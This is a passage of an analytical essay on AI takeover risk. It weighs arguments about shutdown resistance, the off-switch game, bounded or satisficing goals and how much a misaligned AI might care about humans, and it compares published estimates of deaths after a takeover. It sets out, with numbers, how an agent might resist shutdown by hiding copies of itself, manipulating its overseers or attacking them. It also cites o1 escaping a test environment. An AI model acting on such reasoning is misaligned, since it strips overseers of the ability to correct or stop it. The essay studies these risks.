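Thorstad accepts Thornley's first theorem, but points out that it doesn't involve anyone asking the agent to shut down. When Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, he would rather eat it, but if Thorstad tells him to drop it, he would rather drop it. The dog's preference depends on whether anyone has asked, and an AI's preference about shutdown could too.

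One reason an agent might accept shutdown is that the request is evidence of danger. Suppose an agent cares about people, values carrying on safely at 1,000 and values a catastrophe at −100,000. If it thinks carrying on has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the expected value is 899, so it prefers to stay on. If an urgent request to stop raises its estimate to 5 per cent, the expected value falls to −4,050, and it prefers to shut down.

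The agent might also care about doing what people ask. Thornley's third assumption would then no longer hold, because the agent would mind interfering with the button after a request, even if it didn't mind otherwise.

Neither reason applies to a paperclip maximiser. Asking it to stop would make it resist harder, because it would treat the request mainly as evidence that people are more likely to press the button. If the chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the most it would give up to prevent the press rises from 100 clips to 900.

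Thornley anticipates part of this reply in his 2024 paper, where he argues that it is hard to build agents that always do what people want. His doubts about training an agent to leave the button alone would seem to apply to training it to respect requests. Thorstad answers that an agent could often fail to do what people want and still care enough about them not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but isn't going to eat him.

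Researchers also disagree about how far such concern would extend to new situations. Thorstad says that Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that would have led it to behave perfectly in training. Under that assumption, training puts no limits on what the agent wants in unfamiliar situations, and Krakovna and Kramar describe situations in which most of the possible rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that AI systems learn general ideas such as theft, so one that had learned not to steal garden snakes wouldn't steal an albino snake just because it had never seen one.

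Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't predict a catastrophe without further assumptions about what the agent values. But his own reply works only if the agent cares enough about people and takes their request to shut down as good evidence that something is wrong. A very capable agent might care about people and still think it knew better than they did.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game shows when an agent that wants to help people would let them overrule it. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, a human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot wants what is best for the human but isn't sure whether the plan is good for her.

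Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human it serves and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Carrying out the plan at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the human knows what is good for her, she will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Leaving the off switch alone and waiting for her decision therefore has an expected value of 6, which is 4 more than acting at once.

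Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with this aim never loses by waiting for a fully rational human to decide, and that it gains if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. It gains because it learns from her choice. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to go ahead.

People make mistakes, which weakens the result. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

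6(1 − e) − 4e = 6 − 10e,

so the robot waits only if e is below 40 per cent. If it were 95 per cent sure that the plan was good, it would wait only if she made mistakes less than 5 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. In their own calculations, the human mostly makes mistakes when little is at stake, but the same trade-off appears between the robot's uncertainty and her reliability.

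A robot that was certain it knew a person's wishes would defer to her only if she never made mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty therefore partly addresses the worry about an agent that thinks it knows better, but only while the agent remains unsure and thinks people choose well.

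A paperclip maximiser is certain that it wants paperclips, and it isn't trying to do what is best for the human who can switch it off. If she switches it off because its plan would hurt her, it learns nothing about the value of paperclips. It would let her stop it only if she knew something useful about making them. For example, if an engineer wanted to switch it off because she had noticed a crack that was about to wreck the factory, the maximiser would end up with more paperclips by letting her. It would lose that reason once it could find the cracks itself.

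### From resisting shutdown to harming people

An agent can resist shutdown without hurting anyone. Clark lists several responses to the risk that people will overrule an agent, including complying with them, becoming indispensable to them, influencing them and getting rid of them. Which one it chooses depends on how much each would help and how much the agent would lose by it. In the first example, where the agent stood to lose 1,000 clips with a probability of 10 per cent, its options might look like this:

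| Response | Clips used up | Remaining chance of shutdown | Expected clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 10% | 900 |
| Makes itself indispensable | 20 | 3% | 950 |
| Talks people out of pressing the button | 10 | 2% | 970 |
| Hides a copy of itself | 5 | 1% | 985 |
| Attacks the people who could press it | 50 | 30% | 650 |

With these made-up numbers, attacking people is worse than doing nothing. It becomes the best option only if it uses few clips and is very likely to succeed. For example, an attack that used 5 clips and left a 0.5 per cent chance of shutdown would bring an expected 990 clips.

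*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that the agent could also respond by gradually moving its industry into space, where it would depend less on equipment that people control. While it was building that industry, it might do better by cooperating with people than by confronting them.

An argument from shutdown resistance to catastrophe therefore needs at least two more premises. The first is that harming people would serve the agent better than gentler options, and the second is that the agent cares too little about people to be deterred by the harm. Thorstad adds that the agent must resist shutdown even when continuing to operate would lead to a catastrophe, which would badly damage many of the goals it might have. The second premise is true of a paperclip maximiser by definition, but the first depends on its circumstances.

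Clark argues that an agent that wanted people to thrive would have no reason to wipe them out, but might still manipulate the few who could overrule it. Suppose 1,000 overseers control an agent that wants the highest total welfare for eight billion people, all equally well off. Even if manipulating the overseers destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only one part in eight million. The agent would manipulate them for any expected gain larger than that loss. This assumes that nobody else suffers and that the agent sees no value in having people correct its mistakes. If it expected the overseers to prevent an error that would reduce everyone's welfare by 1 per cent, it would have a much stronger reason to leave them alone.

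## Goals limited in amount, time or place

A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it always prefers more clips, so an obvious remedy is to ask an AI for less. People on both sides of the dispute call such goals "narrow", but they often mean different things. A goal can be narrow in subject, as when an agent cares only about paperclips, or limited in what it demands, such as a million paperclips made in this factory by Friday. The maximiser's goal is extremely narrow in subject but unlimited in what it demands. A robot that cooks, cleans and does the laundry for one family has a goal that is much broader in subject, but it could achieve that goal with a few machines and an ordinary electricity supply.

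Giving an agent a goal about only one thing doesn't make it safe. It probably makes the agent more dangerous, because an agent with several goals may find that seizing resources for one of them damages another. The case for small goals, such as Gallow's milk delivery, therefore depends on limits on what they require.

### A million paperclips

Bostrom doubted that a limit on the number of clips would be enough. A discussion of *Superintelligence* published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies quotes his argument that a sensible AI "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed. After making a million clips, it would therefore keep making more in case it had fallen short. It might also build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it could have gone wrong.

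Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to making a million paperclips and 0 to failing. Once it has counted the clips and is 99.9999 per cent sure that there are a million, its expected utility is 0.999999. Another check could raise this by up to 0.000001, because the agent would correct any mistake it found. If using resources doesn't lower its utility, even that gain justifies another check, and because each check leaves a little doubt, the agent never stops checking.

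If each check uses resources the agent values at 0.00001, ten times the most it could gain, it stops. It would have stopped even sooner. If it began with a 1 per cent doubt and each check cut the doubt to a tenth of its previous level, it would gain 0.009, 0.0009 and 0.00009 from the first three checks. It would gain only 0.000009 from a fourth, less than the value of the resources used, so it would stop when it was 99.999 per cent sure.

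An agent that wants only a million paperclips doesn't mind using electricity, so it would need some other reason to stop checking that it has made them. When Bostrom discussed an agent that wanted 32 paperclips, he made it a condition that continuing had no relevant drawback. *Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* points out that people don't check endlessly because they have other things to do with their time. But an agent with several goals may still check endlessly. One that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex could get all three and then use the whole Earth to make sure none was fake.

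Designers could instead penalise the agent for using resources, but the penalty would have to cover everything done on the agent's behalf. Suppose it counts only what the agent itself uses, and that starting a separate checking machine counts as one check. Doing three checks itself would leave the agent with 0.99999 − 0.00003 = 0.99996. Starting the machine, which then checks for ever without further penalty, would leave it with almost 0.99999. The agent would therefore start the machine, and the endless checking would continue.

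### Accepting a good-enough result

Another remedy is to let the agent stop once it is, say, 95 per cent sure of success. Bostrom replies that it might reach 95 per cent in a way that people would not think of or like. The IEET discussion reaches no conclusion about this reply, because it is hard to know how seriously to take such remote possibilities.

Satisficing means accepting a result that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Armstrong argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that this would not make an AI much safer. His satisficer is content when it expects at least nine paperclips, for instance when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. A maximiser with the same goal would expect at least as many, so building or becoming one would also be good enough, and might be easier than carrying out a complicated plan of its own. Yudkowsky makes the same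 point about a very lazy person, who might find that building servants who aren't lazy takes the least effort.

This argument shows only that a satisficer may build a maximiser. If the agent can reach its target in several ways, its choice depends on how it breaks ties, which the definition of satisficing does not specify. An agent that chose the plan needing the least effort would be very unlikely to design a superintelligence to make nine paperclips, since an ordinary machine could make them, but it might design one if its target was a cure for ageing.

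A satisficer sometimes has a positive reason to become a maximiser. One reader of Armstrong's post imagined Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine clips, on a game show. A coin toss decides whether she gets eight clips or reaches a round where she can take nine or turn them down for ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. If she turned herself into a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for ten and expect an average of nine. Other readers replied that she needn't rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. That is true, but in this game she would then behave exactly as a maximiser does.

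Another reply is to apply the cap to the number of clips the agent actually gets. An agent that satisfices on the expected number, with a target of a million, would accept a one-in-a-million chance of two trillion clips, because the expected number is two million. An agent that gives no value to clips beyond the first million would value the same gamble at one clip. It also wouldn't want to be replaced by an ordinary paperclip maximiser, which would take the gamble over a certain million. This answers Armstrong's objection but brings back Bostrom's, because the capped agent maximises its chance of getting a million clips and so will keep checking that it has them unless checking has some downside for it.

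In *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), Armstrong later described an agent with an upper limit as well as a lower one. If it wanted the expected number of clips to be between 900,000 and 1.1 million, it would have no reason to become an ordinary maximiser, which would probably make far too many. Armstrong didn't think the design was directly useful. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a related approach, in which the agent keeps the expected result within a target range and uses separate performance and safety criteria to choose among plans that do so. Those criteria matter because a plan with a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a billion clips, and otherwise none, also has an expected result of a million.

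### Deadlines and impatience

*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* proposes limiting a goal in time as well as amount. After delivering the milk as soon as possible, Gallow's AI could still turn the Earth into computers to make sure it had succeeded. If the order was for milk within the next ten minutes, the AI would no longer have this reason once the time was up, because nothing it did afterwards could change whether it had succeeded.

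A deadline is a good answer to endless checking, provided that the agent cares about delivering the clips and not about being certain later that it delivered them. It doesn't prevent drastic action before the deadline. An agent that wanted as many clips as possible by Friday would still take anything it could turn into clips in that time. For a weak agent that might be a few lorryloads of wire, but nobody knows how much a superintelligence could do in a week.

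A deadline can also make punishment useless. If buying wire gives the agent a 95 per cent chance of finishing by Friday and stealing it gives a 99 per cent chance, a fine on the following Monday won't deter it. Carlsmith and Thornley suggest that short-sighted AIs are less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson responded with a warning that such AIs would have more reason to steal than to tax. Both sides could be right, because a short horizon gives an AI less reason to spend months gaining power, but also less reason to be careful with any power it already has.

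Impatience limits an agent less than a deadline does. Suppose that taking over the world's factories would take 30 days. An agent that counted only clips made by Friday would gain nothing from trying. An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 would value a clip 30 days away at about 4 per cent of a clip today. But a takeover that multiplied its output by a billion would still be worthwhile, even if it took six months.

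*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals, and the over-verification problem* also defends a goal that repeats, such as making exactly ten million clips every year. Taking over the Earth to recount this year's clips could provoke human resistance or a geological disaster, and either could ruin next year's production. After thousands of recounts, those dangers would be more likely than a counting mistake. This argument is convincing while people could still defeat the agent. But a goal that repeats for ever gives the agent a permanent reason to stay switched on and to remove threats to production. People are one of those threats, and the risk of resistance would no longer deter the agent once it could remove them safely.

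### Clips in one factory

Limiting a goal to one place does less than one might expect. Suppose an agent wants as many clips as possible inside one factory and cares about nothing outside it. A building of 100,000 cubic metres, packed solid with steel clips, would hold about 800,000 tonnes. That is less than a thousandth of the world's annual steel output, so filling the factory wouldn't require the whole planet.

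A paperclip maximiser that counts only the clips in one factory might still take resources from outside to protect them. Bostrom argued that an agent that cares only about one small region could always use more resources to make that region safer. The maximiser would value everything outside the factory only as supplies or defences. To keep it in the factory, designers would have to restrict where it could act, as well as where it counted clips.

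### Whether training would teach the limit

Developers train modern AI systems on examples and rewards, so they can't simply write "by Friday" into a system's goals. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers whether a trained model would have goals that extend beyond an "episode", the period over which training rewards or penalises the results of its actions. One reason to think it would is that goals don't have time limits by default. A model given five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of getting the problem solved, and may keep that goal after the five minutes are up.

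However, training penalises a model that sacrifices reward within the episode for something later. In Carlsmith's example, the model spends its five minutes writing a passionate letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century. It gets no reward for this, so training pushes it back towards the task. Developers could also test for long-term goals directly. For instance, they could offer a model that collects gold coins the chance to give up some now for more after the episode, and penalise it if it accepts. Carlsmith warns that this works best before the model understands that it is in training, because a model that did understand might turn down the offer in order to hide its goals.

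Even a model that learned a limit might not learn the one its developers intended. Carlsmith points out that it might learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of simulated steps, and it is unclear what that would mean in days or weeks. Some limits in training also come from the surroundings rather than the goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. It learned to chop as fast as possible, and caused deforestation when moved somewhere new.

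Yudkowsky thinks that unlimited goals are simpler and so more likely to emerge. If training gives an AI a hundred different wants, he expects that at least one of them could always be satisfied a little better with a little more energy. This conclusion depends heavily on how likely each want is to be limited. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance, all hundred would be limited only 0.6 per cent of the time. If each had a 99.9 per cent chance, all hundred would be limited about 90 per cent of the time. The wants may not be independent, since training that limited one might limit the others too. And an unlimited want would lead to a takeover only if the AI's other wants didn't outweigh it.

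### Persistent agents or bounded services

Yudkowsky also argues that companies would not be satisfied with an undemanding AI. If OpenAI built one that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. An AI that gives up easily can't cure cancer, so developers will train their systems to try harder, and there will always be a little more profit in going further. He compares such systems to the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn. A version that gave away a pawn or two once a win was certain would be possible, but no simpler to build.

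Yudkowsky is probably right that customers will pay for persistent AI. But the chess program Stockfish plays relentlessly within a game that ends, and it doesn't try to get a faster computer between games. Working hard at a task is different from seeking more than the task requires. The difference might matter less for a system that understands the world beyond its task. When a hacking exercise broke down during testing, OpenAI's o1 model found another way into the test system and got the answer there. It went beyond the exercise its testers had planned, but it did so to finish a task with a clear end.

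Eric Drexler offers the main alternative to Yudkowsky's picture. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objects that writers usually imagine a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing a goal, an idea they take from idealised models of human decision-makers. In an earlier EA Global talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he described AI systems as doing what someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". He expected such systems eventually to automate every human task, including AI research. *Book Review* (2019), on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of a superintelligent Google Translate, which would translate better than any human but would still only be a translation app.

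*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains why tools like this could be safe even if one describes them as maximising something. Their goals are local and limited in time, so they have no incentive to keep running beyond a certain point. The paper accepts that some people may want to build systems without those limits. Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that structured workflows can direct even superintelligent abilities without agents that have their own agendas.

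Much of what companies and researchers say about AI agents fits Drexler's picture. According to Thompson, OpenAI says its staff give its coding agent Codex "repetitive, well-scoped tasks", and Anthropic says Claude Code can work for several hours on a single task. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (October 2026) proposes that engineers think of agents as "pursuing goals under bounded resources". It treats budgets, requests for help from human supervisors and decisions about when to stop as ordinary parts of an agent's design. The paper does not survey deployed systems, but it suggests that engineers have practical reasons to want limits, since computing time costs money.

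Participants in *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, an online discussion from February 2026, disagreed about what the behaviour of current models implies about future ones. The author observed that current models stop when they finish a task and don't seem to keep seeking greater certainty, as Bostrom's million-clip agent would. One reply was that they stop mainly because they lose track during long tasks, so a more capable model with the same values might carry on. Another was that people will deliberately ask for open-ended action, for example by telling an AI to make things better for them.

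The second reply is harder to answer. Better memory wouldn't by itself make a model pursue more than its task requires, but some tasks have no natural end. If an owner tells an agent to make as much money as possible, the goal has a narrow subject and no limit, much like the paperclip maximiser's. A social media company does the same when it trains an AI to maximise the time people spend on its site. The way people use agents in 2026 therefore supports Drexler's claim that bounded work is useful and common, but not the stronger claim that nobody will build anything else.

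### Which limits could last

Each of these limits leaves the agent with a different motive for taking resources.

| Goal | Motive to take everything |
|---|---|
| A million clips, with resources free | Remains, for endless checking |
| A million clips, with a cost on all resources | Disappears once the possible gain is less than the cost |
| A million clips by Friday | Can remain until Friday, then disappears |
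| As many clips as possible, with later clips worth less | Weaker, but a large enough gain restores it |
| Ten million clips every year | Weaker while people can resist, but never ends |
| As many clips as possible in one factory | Remains, for defence |

The safest combination is a fixed amount, a deadline and a penalty for every resource used, whether by the agent or its helpers. The penalty has to be large compared with what the agent could still gain. Early on, when the agent has only a 50 per cent chance of making its million clips, a penalty of 0.00001 would hardly restrain it.

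The deadline also has to end the agent's goal. If a factory owner gives an agent a new order every Monday, and the agent also cares about next week's order, its goal repeats indefinitely and it has a reason to stay switched on over the weekend. To avoid this, each order would have to matter to the agent only until its own deadline.

A limit lasts longer if the agent has a reason to keep it when it improves itself or builds a successor, a property researchers call reflective stability. An agent that wanted exactly a million clips would have good reason not to turn into something that would make a trillion, so its tendency to preserve its goals can work in people's favour. A simple satisficer, which accepts any result that meets its target, has no such reason, because a maximiser would also meet the target. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) examines whether developers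 need reflective stability. It reports no sign that the language models of the time were going wrong for lack of it, and suggests this might remain true when AI is good enough to take over alignment research. That research might then solve the problem, but a limit that has held in models that rarely redesign themselves may fail once models do so often.

Finally, limiting one AI's goals doesn't limit the next AI's. Yudkowsky remarks that if OpenAI stopped at an undemanding AI, Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on. An agent with a small goal would have little reason to stop them, unless their AI threatened to interfere before the agent's own deadline.

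## Agents that value human survival slightly

A strict paperclip maximiser gives human survival no weight, so it would let everyone die to make one more paperclip. A real misaligned AI might develop a small interest in people along with its other goals. Since keeping humans alive would use so little of what a superintelligence could eventually own, even a slight interest might be enough to save them.

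### How small a weight could be enough

Imagine an agent that cares about the share of all reachable resources it turns into paperclips, with weight 1 − w, and about whether humans survive, with weight w. If sparing humans uses up a share c of all resources, killing them is worth 1 − w to the agent, and sparing them is worth (1 − w)(1 − c) + w. It therefore spares them if

w > (1 − w)c,

which for such small numbers is almost the same as w > c.

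If sparing humans takes a billionth of all resources, an AI will do it if it gives human survival a weight just above a billionth. If sparing them only delays the AI by a month, the weight can be as low as one part in 60 billion. Christiano accepts that an AI with a weight of a trillionth might store people's minds and run them later as programs, but he doesn't think anyone would have to die if the weight were a billionth.

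A weight this small protects people only once the agent is secure. If killing two billion people would raise its chance of winning a conflict from 90 to 90.1 per cent, the expected gain would be a thousandth of the value it places on winning, which is a million times the value it places on human survival if that weight is a billionth. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on deaths after an AI takeover, also thinks that very small motives to spare people would do little to reduce deaths during the takeover.

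### A share of everything or a fixed amount

The formula assumes that the agent's concern for humans grows with its wealth. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes called this a fallacy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than putting 1 per cent of it towards apples. Similarly, an AI might like humans to exist but prefer an extra galaxy.

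Another reader of the notes imagined an AI that counts each killing as −1 and the use of a star as 1,000, so that killing eight billion people would be as bad as losing eight million stars. But about three galaxies pass out of reach every year, each with a hundred billion stars, so the AI would lose eight million stars by waiting a quarter of an hour. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at about three stars, which is an enormous amount per person but in total a tiny share of the universe.

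Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He accepts that an AI that judged only the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the people already using some of it. But humans have other motives too, and he thinks AIs could as well. He says that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. A critic answered that such insensitivity to scale is a human trait that would badly handicap a superintelligence.

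A reluctance to kill seems unlikely to make an AI worse at engineering, so Greenblatt's kind of caring seems possible. But the commenter is right that it isn't likely just because sparing humans would take few resources. That helps only if the AI's concern for people grows with its resources, or if it objects to killing them whatever it would gain.

### Christiano's case for a little kindness

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), Soares argues that wanting other kinds of minds to flourish is part of humanity's inheritance, and that an AI won't come to want this just by being intelligent. Christiano agreed in the comments, but objected to the suggestion that an AI would have no kindness at all. By kindness he means giving some resources to help existing weaker agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively give much more than a millionth of their resources. A trillionth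 would be only about $100 a year.

His main argument is that a mind with many preferences has many chances for at least one of them to be kind. If an AI had 1,000 independent preferences, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being kind, there would be a 99.3 per cent chance that at least one was kind. Training would also put hardly any pressure on an AI to lose such a small amount of kindness. It might encourage kindness, because AIs learn from human writing and developers reward them for treating people well.

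Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. Christiano understands him to mean that evolved aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being kind and AIs almost none. Christiano himself draws the opposite conclusion from the list. If ten separate things made humans kinder, kindness has many possible causes, and other minds would probably have some causes of their own.

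He finds one of Yudkowsky's arguments more persuasive. Evolution shaped humans while they were not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as the AIs become more capable. If kindness lowered an AI's score in training, enough training would remove it.

Christiano's main argument also depends on the preferences being fairly independent. If all 1,000 came from the same source and were either all kind or all unkind, the chance of any kindness would be only 0.5 per cent. More varied preferences also make other motives more likely. A commenter on Soares's essay asked why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also take a trillionth part of pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in exercising arbitrary power. The commenter thought death might be preferable to whatever such an AI did with people. Christiano replied that an AI could well have wishes about humans that conflict with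 what humans want. He denied only that it would be indifferent enough to use them for their atoms.

His argument is therefore better evidence against complete indifference than for good treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares reject even the weaker conclusion. *Resources for Chapter 5*, on their book's website, says that AI is unlikely to care about people "even a small amount".

### Whether the people now alive would benefit

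Soares doubts that people would welcome the form a little kindness would take. An AI might use a trillionth of its resources to grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people might survive the results. The AI would also have to decide what satisfying a baby's preferences means, including whether the baby should grow up.

He argues more generally that an agent may not act on a slight interest in one thing if the same resources can buy something similar that it likes better. For example, he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on satisfying them in a way that led them to develop and learn the meaning of friendship.

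Christiano replied in the same discussion that most people trying to help some creatures would try something else if they found that the creatures hated the help. An agent doesn't need a complete theory of what humans want to notice that they don't want to be killed. This is a good answer if the AI cares about what people want. Soares became somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep humans and change them to suit itself, instead of killing them.

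Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where this exchange took place, thinks agents might lose their kindness towards existing creatures after careful reflection. He expects that he would eventually see no reason to favour the minds that happened to be alive in 2022 over better minds that could exist. An AI that reflected on its concern for humans might likewise redirect it to some idealised version of a human. For a language model, that might be something much better than people at producing internet text.

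Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99 per cent of their kindness to existing creatures if they had more time to think. Another participant argued that an AI with some kindness would avoid any change it could foresee ending in horror. Habryka answered that the process might horrify him without horrifying the AI. An agent's tendency to preserve its goals doesn't settle the dispute, because an AI could believe it was preserving its kindness while working out what kindness really required.

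An AI might also use substitutes to satisfy an interest in humans. One reader of Greenblatt's notes expected an AI with some leftover interest in people to simulate crude humans who praised its work all day. Greenblatt thinks much of the effort to keep humans alive would come from a wish to respect their preferences, which substitutes wouldn't satisfy.

Wanting humans to exist is different from wanting the people now alive to get what they want, and only the second clearly protects those people. People have both attitudes toward animals. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but wouldn't mind a future without chickens.

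### What an AI could learn by imitating people

An AI that closely imitated humans might inherit their reluctance to destroy humanity. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even a very advanced AI trained to imitate people would probably not take total control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. No human has ever had such control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. Doing both would make the AI easy to distinguish from a human, which its training would discourage.

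A critic in the online discussion of the paper replied that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is weak evidence of what people would do with that power. A defender of the argument answered that the desire for wealth usually levels off, so someone who had just received $10 million would have little reason to take risks to reach $10 trillion. The critic would be surprised if fewer than a tenth of people wanted the $10 trillion without other people's consent, if they could get and keep it. The critic also expects imitators to be safe, but mainly because they won't become extremely powerful.

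The critic is right about control, but Cohen and Hutter have a stronger case about extinction, since even a tyrant usually wants people to rule. Yet human writing is also full of cruelty and indifference, and a system that can imitate many kinds of people can imitate Hitler as well as Gandhi. Humans probably devote more than a millionth of their resources to helping animals, but they devote far more to using them for food. Imitation makes an AI less likely to be completely indifferent to people, but it doesn't determine which human attitude the AI will act on.

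Cohen and Hutter also limit their claim to imitators. Developers train reinforcement learning agents to be as competent as possible, and Cohen and Hutter think such agents could pose a serious risk of extinction if the agents plan over the long term. But developers now train AI systems on rewards as well as human examples, so the argument applies to only part of their training.

### Greenblatt's estimates

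In notes from 2025, Greenblatt tries to quantify these considerations. He assumes that misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, and excludes cases where they did so through deals with humans that they mostly honour. He expects about half of the people now alive to die on average, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25 per cent. He counts an outcome as extinction only if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. He counts changing people drastically without their consent as killing them, but not turning them into computer programs if they agree to it, or would on reflection.

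Greenblatt first guessed there was an 85 per cent chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare humans, either from their own preferences or because others, such as aliens, paid them to. He put the chance that a small motive would not be enough at 20 per cent, because the AI might be impatient or in a race with other AIs. It might also never get round to such a minor priority, which he says is normal for human organisations. That leaves a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that humans would be spared, which he rounds to 70. He also saw a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, and this improved the odds slightly.

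He attributes 15 percentage points of the extinction risk to industrial expansion, about 5 to the takeover itself, and 4 to AIs that actively want people dead or drastically changed. The total is 24, or roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average, which adds 26 points and brings expected deaths to around half of all people.

In later comments on the notes, Greenblatt was less optimistic. He gave a 35 per cent chance that AIs would care enough about people, for their own sake, to use more than a ten-billionth of their resources to keep them alive. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided that the AIs cared about trade with parties they would never meet and nobody offered more for a different outcome. He also raised his estimate that industrial expansion would kill most people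 from about 25 per cent to 35 per cent, and put the chance of something like extinction at around 25 per cent.

If caring and trade were independent, the chance that AIs would have at least one of these motives would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 = 84 per cent, close to Greenblatt's original 85. But he agrees that they are linked. If humans wouldn't care enough to rescue people in another world, that would be evidence against both. The conditions he attaches to trade could lower the figure further. Much of his optimism therefore depends on payment from outsiders, so someone who accepts his view of kindness but doubts that anyone would pay should expect many more deaths.

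### How other estimates compare

In his exchange with Soares, Christiano gave a roughly 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. This is close to Greenblatt's figure but measures something different. The average share of humanity killed would be 50 per cent if half of all takeovers killed everyone and the rest killed nobody, but about 12 per cent if that half killed two billion people each.

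Levin, another writer on AI, gave a more polarised estimate in a 2026 response to Greenblatt. He gives a 29 per cent chance of extinction or of a few humans surviving in something like a zoo, an 8 per cent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills fewer than 1 per cent. These figures cover futures with and without a takeover. If a takeover happens, he expects about 89 per cent of people to die.

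He thinks people would fight back if an AI's industry began to boil the oceans, so the AI would either lose or exterminate them. Hospitals, power grids and armies can limit deaths for a while, but many people die suddenly once these fail. He compares this to airliner accidents, which usually kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a middling share.

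The airliner comparison is weak, because a crashing plane can't decide to spare the remaining passengers. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, since a very slight concern for humans would do little to restrain an AI while humans could still threaten it. In reply to similar worries, Greenblatt said that human coups kill surprisingly few people. Commenters on his notes pointed out that coup leaders usually want people to rule over, which an AI might not.

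Levin doesn't explain how he reached 89 per cent, but the figure fits a calculation that leaves out takeovers with few deaths. If half of people die on average in the middle group of outcomes, the result is (0.29 + 0.04) / 0.37 = 0.89. Counting 10 of the 63 percentage points as takeovers would lower the result to about 70 per cent. Part of his disagreement with Greenblatt may therefore be about how many takeovers with few deaths to include.

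| Who | Estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt (original notes) | 50% of people die on average; 25% chance of extinction | Misaligned AIs take over |
| Christiano | 50% chance that billions die | AI takes over |
| Levin | 89% of people die on average | AI takes over, perhaps leaving out takeovers with few deaths |
| Levin | 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction | No assumption that AI takes over |
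| Yudkowsky and Soares | Extinction "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival | People rush to build AI smarter than humans |

These are all personal judgements, and nobody has observed an AI takeover. Greenblatt calls his own notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim certainty either. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares their book's title to a warning to a friend lifting a vial of poison.

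Greenblatt's original figures assume a takeover, so they have to be multiplied by the chance of one to give the overall risk. Someone who accepted them and thought a takeover 20 per cent likely would put the chance of extinction from a takeover at 5 per cent, and an average person's chance of dying from one at 10 per cent.

### Survival without control

Greenblatt assumes that AIs have taken effectively all power, so all the survivors in his estimates have lost control of their future. They might not be poor, though, because he says that giving humans a whole star would use less than one part in 10²⁰ of the AI's resources once it had begun to expand.

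The AI could lose much more by leaving people free than by just keeping them alive. If it gives human survival a weight of a billionth, and leaving people free to build a rival AI adds a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that it will lose everything, the expected loss is ten times that weight. The AI would rather keep people alive under guard. Even with a weight of a thousandth, it would accept such a risk only if it valued people's freedom as well as their survival.

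Monkeys are in a similar position. A billionth of the world's annual output is about $100,000. People spend more than that on monkeys, but they have still cleared much of the monkeys' habitat, and the monkeys have no say in what happens to the rest. Christiano thinks that allowing an AI takeover would be a serious and irreversible decision, and probably a mistake, even if it didn't kill billions of people.

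## Experiments on shutdown and unauthorised means in language models

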